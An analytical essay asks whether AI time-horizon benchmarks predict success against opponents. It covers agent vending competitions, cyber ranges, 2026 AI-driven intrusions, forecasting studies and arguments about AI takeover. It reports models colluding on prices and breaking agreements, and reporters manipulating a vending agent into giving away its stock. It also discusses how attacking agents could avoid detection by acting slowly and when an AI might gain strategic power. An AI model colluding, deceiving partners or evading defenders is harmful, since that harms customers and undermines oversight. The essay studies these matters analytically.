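A vending game from July 2026 shows how quickly the best move can change. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed for a simulated year. They could e-mail each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

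To see why breaking the agreement was tempting, suppose 300 customers each want a drink and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192. But the others can reply with $2.13, and if the undercutting continues, the price falls towards the $1.50 each bottle costs and none of them makes much. Whether breaking the agreement is profitable depends on how soon the others notice and how they respond. In the actual results, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, ahead of Sol.

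Later models behaved differently in the same setting. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An opponent that had learned to expect collusion from Opus 5 would therefore have been wrong to expect it from Opus 5.5.

In September, Andon Labs tested three new models both alone and against each other, which allows a direct comparison.

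| Model | Alone (six runs) | With rivals (four games) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less with rivals nearby, partly because they had to share customers. GPT-6 Sol, the leader in the solo runs, stayed well ahead and won three of the four games. If the three models had been equally good, it would have had an 11% chance of winning at least three. Grok 4.7 lost its lead over Opus 5.5, but they finished less than $200 apart.

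This is the most direct evidence for transfer from a fixed environment to a contest with rivals, although four games are very few. The payoff table also implies a limit to this evidence, because the three agents met without any chance to study each other and search for a weakness, as the researchers did with KataGo. Birch's directors, by contrast, would have months to study Alder.

### Real customers and real money

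Real people are less predictable than simulated ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. It chose suppliers, set prices and handled staff requests. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the shop was not profitable, because Claude's mistakes added up and customers could exploit the discounts it gave.

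A second phase went better, but Anthropic introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and additional roles at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Its agents made all the business decisions, while people could do physical tasks, such as restocking, for a fee.

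Customers who wanted the agent to fail did much more damage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a vending agent into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt. A group of inventive people was now looking for requests the agent would wrongly accept, though its ordinary work had not become longer or more complicated. The result corresponds to the worst-case column in Alder's table, since the reporters chose whatever worked against this particular agent.

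The model behind that shop is now old, and newer agents may resist such tricks better. But recent trials with real money have also gone badly, even without a determined opponent. In September 2026, according to Slashdot, SFGate's reporter found an AI-run store in San Francisco with no customers and mounting losses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models must invent their own businesses and make a profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, published on December 5.

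Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a way to take payments, a website and e-mail, but no human could help. All 15 lost money, and together they made only 12 sales.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
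| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Profit was therefore a poor measure of which model was best at business in this trial. Claude arguably did better, since it made 11 of the 12 sales. The trial was also very short for a new company, and its rules banned unsolicited messages to possible customers, so a skilled person might well have lost money too.

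Most of these customers had no interest in what the agents offered, but none were resisting them. An agent has to overcome that indifference before opposition becomes relevant. Alder would be in a similar position if Birch's shareholders never opened its letters.

### Do the rankings match time horizons?

No one seems to have tested directly whether time horizons predict how well a model carries out long plans against opponents. Opus 4.6 has both a METR time horizon of about 12 hours and a Vending-Bench 2 balance of $8,018, but few of the models that now earn more have a published METR horizon.

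A measure of general ability allows a rough comparison. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models top the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale that Naam used to estimate horizons. By Naam's method, Fable 5.2 would therefore have one of the longest horizons of any model. But it came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, earning 58% as much as Gemini 4 Carbon and less than the older Opus 4.7. The gap of nearly $6,900 between it and Gemini 4 Carbon is probably too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 also did worse than its predecessor.

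Over longer periods, Vending-Bench 2 scores and time horizons rise together. Andon Labs finds that the best score has grown by about $822 a month, close to a straight line (R² = 0.95), while time horizons have grown exponentially. The best score roughly doubled from Opus 4.6 in February to Gemini 4 Carbon in mid-November. At one doubling every 131 days, horizons would have grown more than fourfold in that time. This difference doesn't prove that agents improve more slowly when others try to exploit them, because a vending machine's sales are limited and earnings need not rise in proportion to skill.

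A simple correlation between horizons and leaderboard scores would also be misleading, because Andon Labs' leaderboard has more than 60 models of very different ages, and newer models do better at almost everything. The two rankings would probably look similar even if horizons had no special connection with handling suppliers. A more informative test would compare models released within a few months of each other and check whether those with longer horizons on METR's enlarged suite win in the Arena.

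Even in that test, the opponents would be only mildly hostile. A dishonest supplier wants to overcharge the agent but still make a sale, and the operator of a rival vending machine gains nothing by destroying the market. Birch's directors, by contrast, would count it as a success if the whole bid collapsed.

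## What do cyberattack tests and real incidents show?

The people who defend a computer network, like Birch's directors, want an attack to fail completely. Cyberattacks are also similar to the software work used to measure time horizons. METR's suite already contains security problems, and breaking into a network takes many of the same skills as debugging an unfamiliar program. But the defenders of a real network prepare it against intruders, watch for them and remove them. Cyber tests therefore let researchers add opposition while keeping the type of work roughly the same, although most tests so far have included prepared defenses but no one who watches for intruders and removes them.

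### Time horizons for hacking

In July 2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five collections of security tasks, ranging from commands that take people seconds to contest problems that take them hours. In these contests, called capture the flag, competitors break into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text. The same researcher acknowledged in a follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), that the human completion times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates and that all the longer tasks came from contests.

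Later studies used better data on how long tasks take people. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

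| Study | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* | 50% | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | about 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The studies agree much more on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are. Going from 6 minutes to 3 hours takes almost five doublings, which would need more than two years at Lyptus's rate, but the two sets of models are less than a year apart. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tasks, human times and test conditions. As with METR, the horizon also depends on whose times are used. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) calculated a horizon from a live contest that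 8,129 human teams had entered, using the times of the top 1%. These teams are presumably faster than a typical professional, so using their times makes every task look shorter and lowers the AI's horizon.

Opus 4.6's three-hour horizon in Lyptus's tests is about a quarter of its 12-hour horizon on METR's software tasks. Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens, which may explain some of the gap.

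AISI's tasks soon became too easy. By spring 2026, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview always solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) extends these trends, using work by METR and AISI to argue that AI could automate months-long cyber campaigns within years if progress continues. Defenders would have months to notice a real campaign of that length, but nobody defends the systems in a contest while competitors attack them.

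### Whole networks without defenders

AISI knew about this weakness by February 2025. In a talk that month, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that contest problems were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to work through from beginning to end.

One of the ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to gentic.news. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Both models were close to perfect on separate problems of 8 to 12 hours, so a success rate nearer to half at 20 hours is roughly what we would expect from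 a time horizon. The comparison is loose because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the ranges.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

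The models received a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no instructions on how to reach the goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. METR's original tasks mostly left out this kind of open-ended investigation.

Even 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all 12 runs were against the same network.

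The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so they began almost as if they had already broken in, though without any login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the next version of the range will test attacks from outside and inside separately.

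| Feature of opposition | Was it present in Zero Energy? |
| --- | --- |
| Defenders prepare the target in advance | Yes: outside security specialists helped to build and review it |
| Software blocks some attacks automatically | Yes, though AISI had to turn off one of the usual protections |
| The intruder has to get in from outside | Only partly, because of the setup error |
| People or AI systems notice the intruder and respond | No |
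| Real employees use the network | No |

It is as if Birch's lawyers had written strong takeover defences into the company's rules and the whole board had then gone away. Alder would still have to get past those defences, but nobody would add new ones when it found a way around them.

AISI accepts that the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. It also regards the result as a minimum, because a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve performance.

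### What active defence would change

AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, and other researchers have started running attacking agents against defending agents. The results of such tests depend on the choice of defender. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders, so they can't show how the balance between the two sides is changing.

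Agents may be too fast for human defenders. In 2025, intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, according to figures from the security company Mandiant in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). That is more than 20 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

But the 14 days depend on how the intruders behaved. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that attackers often act slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Suppose a fast, conspicuous agent needs 15 hours and has a 10% chance of being caught each hour. It would finish undetected 21% of the time. A cautious agent that needs 300 hours but has a 0.1% chance of being caught each hour would finish undetected 74% of the time. A time horizon doesn't measure how much attention an agent attracts, so the agent's caution wouldn't raise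 its score.

Defenders can change both numbers. In the same paper's model, the chance of a breach is especially sensitive to the relative speed of attack and defence. Defenders can slow an attacker by, for example, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### The attacks of 2026

Real incidents include the defenders that the tests leave out, but we usually know much less about what the AI did. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

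In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR has since investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Hugging Face reported that the agents took many thousands of actions, and that AI helped its own staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues from this that defences need to be faster, but it does not claim a measured advantage for attackers or defenders, since nobody has a common measure of how fast each works.

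On November 24, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than people without such tools, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks that the NCSC had seen.

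The NCSC also found that the agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. So at least some of these agents did the technical work well but hid it poorly, a weakness that Zero Energy would not have penalised.

These attackers often relied on cheap open models, which are weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Their attacks show what happens when ordinary criminals get capable agents, but not how the strongest models would do against an alert security team.

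### Poor security or new ability?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, both prominent critics of the AI industry, reject the idea that the summer's incidents showed a leap in ability. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), they argue that the hacking cases were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of "runaway models" makes the products seem powerful and shifts responsibility away from the companies that built and ran them.

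The evidence on methods largely supports them. An agent that gets in with an exposed password hasn't shown much skill, and the NCSC describes the autumn attacks similarly. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head, Richard Horne, attributes the danger to weaknesses "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find on a huge scale.

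But poor security and new ability can both contribute to an attack. Suppose 1% of companies have left a serious weakness open. A criminal who doesn't care which company they rob can have an agent check 1,000 of them and expect to find ten that are vulnerable. Before agents made such searches easy, most of those ten might have gone unnoticed for years. An attacker who needs to get into one particular company has only a 1% chance of finding it open, however easy the search is. Success by criminals who can choose their victims is therefore weak evidence that a plan like Alder's would work, because Alder has to succeed against Birch.

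Zero Energy is a better test of the disagreement, and its results came out more than two months after Gebru and Bender's article. Its designers had tried to close the obvious gaps, but both Astra models still got in. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's incidents don't show what Astra can do. Gebru and Bender's explanation fits those incidents much better than it fits the Zero Energy result.

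### How well did horizons forecast this?

Growth in time horizons on software tasks was a good guide to how fast AIs were improving at hacking. AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months on cyber tasks and every 4.2 months on METR's software tasks over a similar period. These estimates were less stable than their agreement suggests, since AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had been eight months as recently as November 2025.

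Forecasts of AI's cyberattack capability were too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon at 80% success. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the best models would have reached about two hours by November 2026, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Instead, that model reliably completed an attack that AISI considers significantly harder than its 20-hour one. Part of the difference comes from a larger token budget, as the median run used 73 million tokens. But Mythos Preview had already beaten the trend in the spring within the old token limit. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Naam found the opposite error in workplace data, where benchmark trends led to forecasts that were too high.

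Horizons also didn't predict how suddenly one attack would become possible. If each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success, going from 5% to 95% at a given task length takes eight and a half doublings, or about three years at METR's recent rate. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within months. Progress was more gradual across a varied set of 226 challenges on which the security firm Irregular tested two of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. A horizon describes this kind of average, so defenders can't use it to predict when a model will be able to break into a specific network.

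GPT-6 Astra left the other 140 challenges unsolved, so its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't extend to every target. Time horizons are probably least reliable for predicting attacks on networks that someone is monitoring, because they don't take stealth into account.

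## How much does planning further ahead help in a world that is hard to predict?

A command on a computer network usually has the same effect next month as today, but Alder's bid depends on share prices, judges and hundreds of shareholders, which are hard to predict even a few months ahead. In a world like that, an agent could be very good at long tasks and still gain little from a long plan.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

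The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, use this point to argue that AI is unlikely to take control by out-planning people. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, and they grant for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that can plan over years. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Systems that involve many people become unpredictable beyond some distance, where even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule.
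2. A better long-term strategist is better mainly because it predicts distant consequences more accurately.
3. So beyond that distance, greater ability adds little to strategy.
4. An AI with long-term aims would have to compete with people who have excellent AI tools for short-term work.
5. So it would have no decisive advantage over them.

They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to make a huge difference to the engineering and a much smaller one to the choice of strategy.

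Their main evidence is that elaborate weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days but lose this advantage further ahead. They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees only 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. The test scores are weak evidence because medical schools select students partly by exam results, and because executives' scores rose with the size of their company, from 0.4 in the smallest group. Running a bigger company presumably takes more long-range planning.

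Barak and Edelman's argument depends most on the claim that an AI's human rivals have equally good tools and use them equally well. If that is true, the argument could hold even for an AI that hardly looks ahead and gains its advantage from thousands of good short-term decisions. Otherwise, such an AI could win however unpredictable the distant future is.

In the same essay, Barak and Edelman argued that reinforcement learning would struggle with long tasks, because the chance of reaching any reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. This argument has also held up badly, since developers have used reinforcement learning to make much of the recent progress in coding, though mostly on work that a program can check.

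### When extra depth stops paying

A calculation shows how unpredictability limits planning. It measures error as a percentage of the error of a simple rule, such as assuming that Birch's shareholders will behave as shareholders usually do. Alder's forecaster starts with an error of 10%, because some facts are already uncertain, and the error doubles every month until it reaches 100%. A second forecaster starts with an error of 1%.

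| Months ahead | Alder's forecaster | Better forecaster | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 2 | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| 3 | 80% | 8% | 72 points |
| 4 | 100% | 16% | 84 points |
| 5 | 100% | 32% | 68 points |
| 6 | 100% | 64% | 36 points |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The better forecaster's lead grows for four months and is gone by the seventh. Barak and Edelman describe the same pattern using a rule from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock advises forecasters to work on questions of moderate difficulty and skip those so easy that a rule of thumb is enough or so hard that nothing helps.

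Suppose preparing for each further month costs Alder $1.5 million, and perfect foresight about that month would be worth $5 million, with the value falling in proportion to the forecast's error. Alder should then plan two months ahead with its own forecaster and six with the better one. Making the better forecaster ten times more accurate again would extend this to nine months, and another tenfold improvement would extend it to twelve, so each tenfold gain in accuracy adds only three or four months.

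The result depends on errors doubling over time. If most of the uncertainty came instead from new chance events, such as a judge falling ill, better knowledge at the start would help even less. But some facts stay the same for years. If one family owns 40% of Birch and has sworn never to sell, Alder can plan around that far beyond the seventh month.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to modify one's environment). Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think people can stop this from turning into power. In *A guide to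 understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems. For example, a very capable agent couldn't buy Birch without a bank account or the authority to sign contracts.

They also think that people already perform close to the limit in many areas, because the remaining error is irreducible. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

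The condition about self-interest matters because people are harder to persuade when they stand to lose by agreeing. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise persuasion tests in which people lose nothing by agreeing, or at most give up a £20 bonus to charity. Alder would find it easier to persuade shareholders to accept a good price than to persuade Birch's finance director to risk prison by leaking the accounts. However, an agent with money could often avoid having to persuade people to act against their interests by paying them enough to make helping worthwhile.

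Critics disagree about what the forecasting test would show. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that events have overtaken both predictions or soon will. Daniel Reeves, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), thinks the prediction about forecasting is probably right but proves little. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, predicted sports results and film revenues only slightly more accurately than very simple models did. He thinks most forecasting is like predicting next month's weather. But he expects AI to become far better than people at most other things, and he compares forecasting to a children's board game that involves no skill, where AI's failure to dominate would not show that AI will be harmless.

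### Winning without seeing far ahead

Small advantages can add up over many decisions. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), from Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, estimates how much the best possible AI could improve on prediction markets. When a market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, such an AI might give it 54% to 62% on average. If an edge like this let someone win 54% of even-money bets, they would have a 76% chance of being ahead after 100 independent bets and over 99% after 1,000. Alder makes only one bid, but it includes hundreds of smaller choices about whom to call and what to offer, and the edge helps with those as long as no single mistake is fatal.

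Planners can also revise their plans. In *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, models that could read about recent events made steadily smaller errors on prediction-market questions as the date of the answer approached. A planner who waits for such information doesn't need to predict month seven at the start.

In the example above, revision helps both forecasters. If each makes a single plan at the start of the year, Alder's forecaster gains $4 million after costs and the better one gains $14.7 million. If both make a new plan each month with up-to-date facts, they gain $30 million and $40.8 million. The better forecaster's lead is almost the same in dollars, but Alder's forecaster now gains 74% as much as the better one, up from 27%. So revision makes long plans workable in an unpredictable world, but it also makes superior foresight less decisive. The exception is an irreversible step,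 such as an announcement Alder makes in March whose result depends on what happens in October.

Speed and numbers may matter more than foresight. Alder's forecaster could cut its error from 20% to about 12% just by replanning every week instead of every month. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build narrow automated tools and keep overall control. This seems right for a takeover that lasts months, but less so for cyberattacks, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network took less than a day.

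Barak and Edelman attribute humanity's achievements mainly to many people sharing knowledge, and much less to individual brilliance. Thousands of AI copies that share what they learn might become powerful in the same way, even if none of them is a great strategist.

Noise lowers the better planner's chance of winning even when its rivals face the same noise. Suppose skill plus luck decides a contest, and the stronger side's lead in skill equals one standard deviation of luck. The stronger side wins 84% of the time. If the standard deviation of luck doubles, it wins only 69% of the time. More noise therefore makes a stronger attacker less likely to win, but it raises a weaker attacker's chance from 16% to 31%, which should worry defenders who rely on being stronger.

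A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI needs to find only one case in which intricate strategy gives it a large advantage. An agent that can choose its plan may look for one that relies on the predictable parts of the world. For example, it might avoid a shareholder vote and instead attack a computer system that nobody has changed for years.

### AI against expert forecasters

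Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that in July several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

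But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that some models copied the market prices they were shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but an independent check is consistent with its claim. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant, human or AI, reliably beat the market price it had received.

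Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on the same questions. In the table, zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | AI team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
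| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But overall, AI now forecasts about as well as the best people, which is still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The next year or two should show whether AI levels off at that level. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that it will go far beyond top human forecasters.

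These results provide little evidence about forecasts of distant events. All the questions in the spring tournament, for example, concerned events that Metaculus could settle between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions about periods from a week to ten years, but most of those settled so far are short-range. No comparison from 2026 seems to report how the difference between AI and expert forecasters changes with how far ahead they are forecasting.

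The closest evidence is older and compares models with market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached, because traders reacted faster to news. This may not contradict Barak and Edelman, though it might seem to, because their claim is about the lead over a simple rule, and early market prices may be poor when few people have traded. The result is also evidence against assuming that AI always reacts faster, although every model in this test had to rely on the same search results.

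Planning also requires conditional forecasts. Alder's managers need to know whether Birch's largest shareholder will sell if Alder raises its offer, as well as whether the shareholder will sell by June. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts he spoke to in November thought it still trailed top superforecasters.

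Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If Alder raises its offer mainly when shareholders are reluctant, higher offers will tend to coincide with refusals without causing them. To study cause and effect directly, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one thing changed.

### What this means for time horizons

Barak and Edelman count designing a bridge as a short-term goal, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. By that definition every task in METR's original suite is short-term, however many hours it takes, because a program can score the result as soon as the agent submits it. A one-month horizon on such tasks would show that an agent can do a month of checkable work, but not that it can tell in March which action will have the best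 results in October.

If the argument holds, a longer time horizon overstates the strategic gain. An agent whose horizon rises from a day to a month can complete tasks about twenty times as long, but in the example above, even a tenfold improvement in accuracy would let it predict usefully only a few months further ahead.

If the argument fails because speed and numbers matter more than foresight, the time horizon could understate the gain instead, because a thousand copies of an agent, each working ten times as fast as a person, have the same time horizon as a single slow copy.

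Freeciv could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could have agents with different horizons play many games from the same positions. They could vary how much depends on chance, how often the agents may revise their plans, and how many copies work together. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that the stronger agents' lead will shrink as chance plays a larger part, provided that their opponents have equally good short-term tools.

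## Do measures of economic value and remote work do better?

Alder's managers might pay a freelancer to make a short video presenting their offer to Birch's shareholders. They wouldn't care much how many hours the video took, as long as they could use it. Several benchmarks apply a similar standard to AI agents. They give agents the kind of work people pay for and assess that work by its price, or by whether the result is good enough for a client, instead of by how long a person would need.

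### Three benchmarks built from paid work

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) uses real freelance software jobs, and the payments attached to them, to test whether language models could earn $1 million. It is the closest of these benchmarks to METR's suite because all the jobs are in software.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital, chosen for having the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a customer. Another expert in the same occupation compares the agent's result with a professional's, without being told which is which. The usual score is the share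 of comparisons that the agent wins or ties.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. In one, the agent must make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of its features. Three graders compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority of graders accept the agent's version.

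The index also has two measures based on money, "dollars earned" and "autoflation". Suppose the index contained three projects that cost $100, $200 and $700 when people did them, and an agent could complete only the first, for $10. The automation rate would be 33%, but the agent's dollars earned would be $100 out of $1,000, or 10%. Autoflation is the percentage by which the total cost falls if each project goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it. Here the total would fall from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation would be 9%.

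| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own jobs | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 8.6 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average value | $391 | $633 |
| Graders' question | Which result is better? | Would a reasonable client accept the agent's result? |

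### From the first scores to late 2026

The best early scores on the two benchmarks were far apart. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on GDPval. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Some agents handed in eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, or pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

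Three OpenAI models have scores on both benchmarks, though not always with the same settings.

| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | Remote Labor Index (automation rate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The last GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the GDPval score almost doubled, but the number of completed freelance projects rose only from four to six. A model can therefore improve greatly at one kind of paid work and barely at all at another.

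Claude Fable 5 has the highest automation rate so far, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 is second with 8.3%. When the results appeared in July, Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also lists Fable 5 first. No scores seem to be available for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

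The success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, which multiplied the odds of success by about seven. If each doubling of a time horizon doubles those odds, as in the earlier worked example, this equals almost three doublings, which would take about a year at METR's recent rate. Progress on varied work that people judge has therefore been at least as fast as progress on METR's tasks, which supports the case for transfer.

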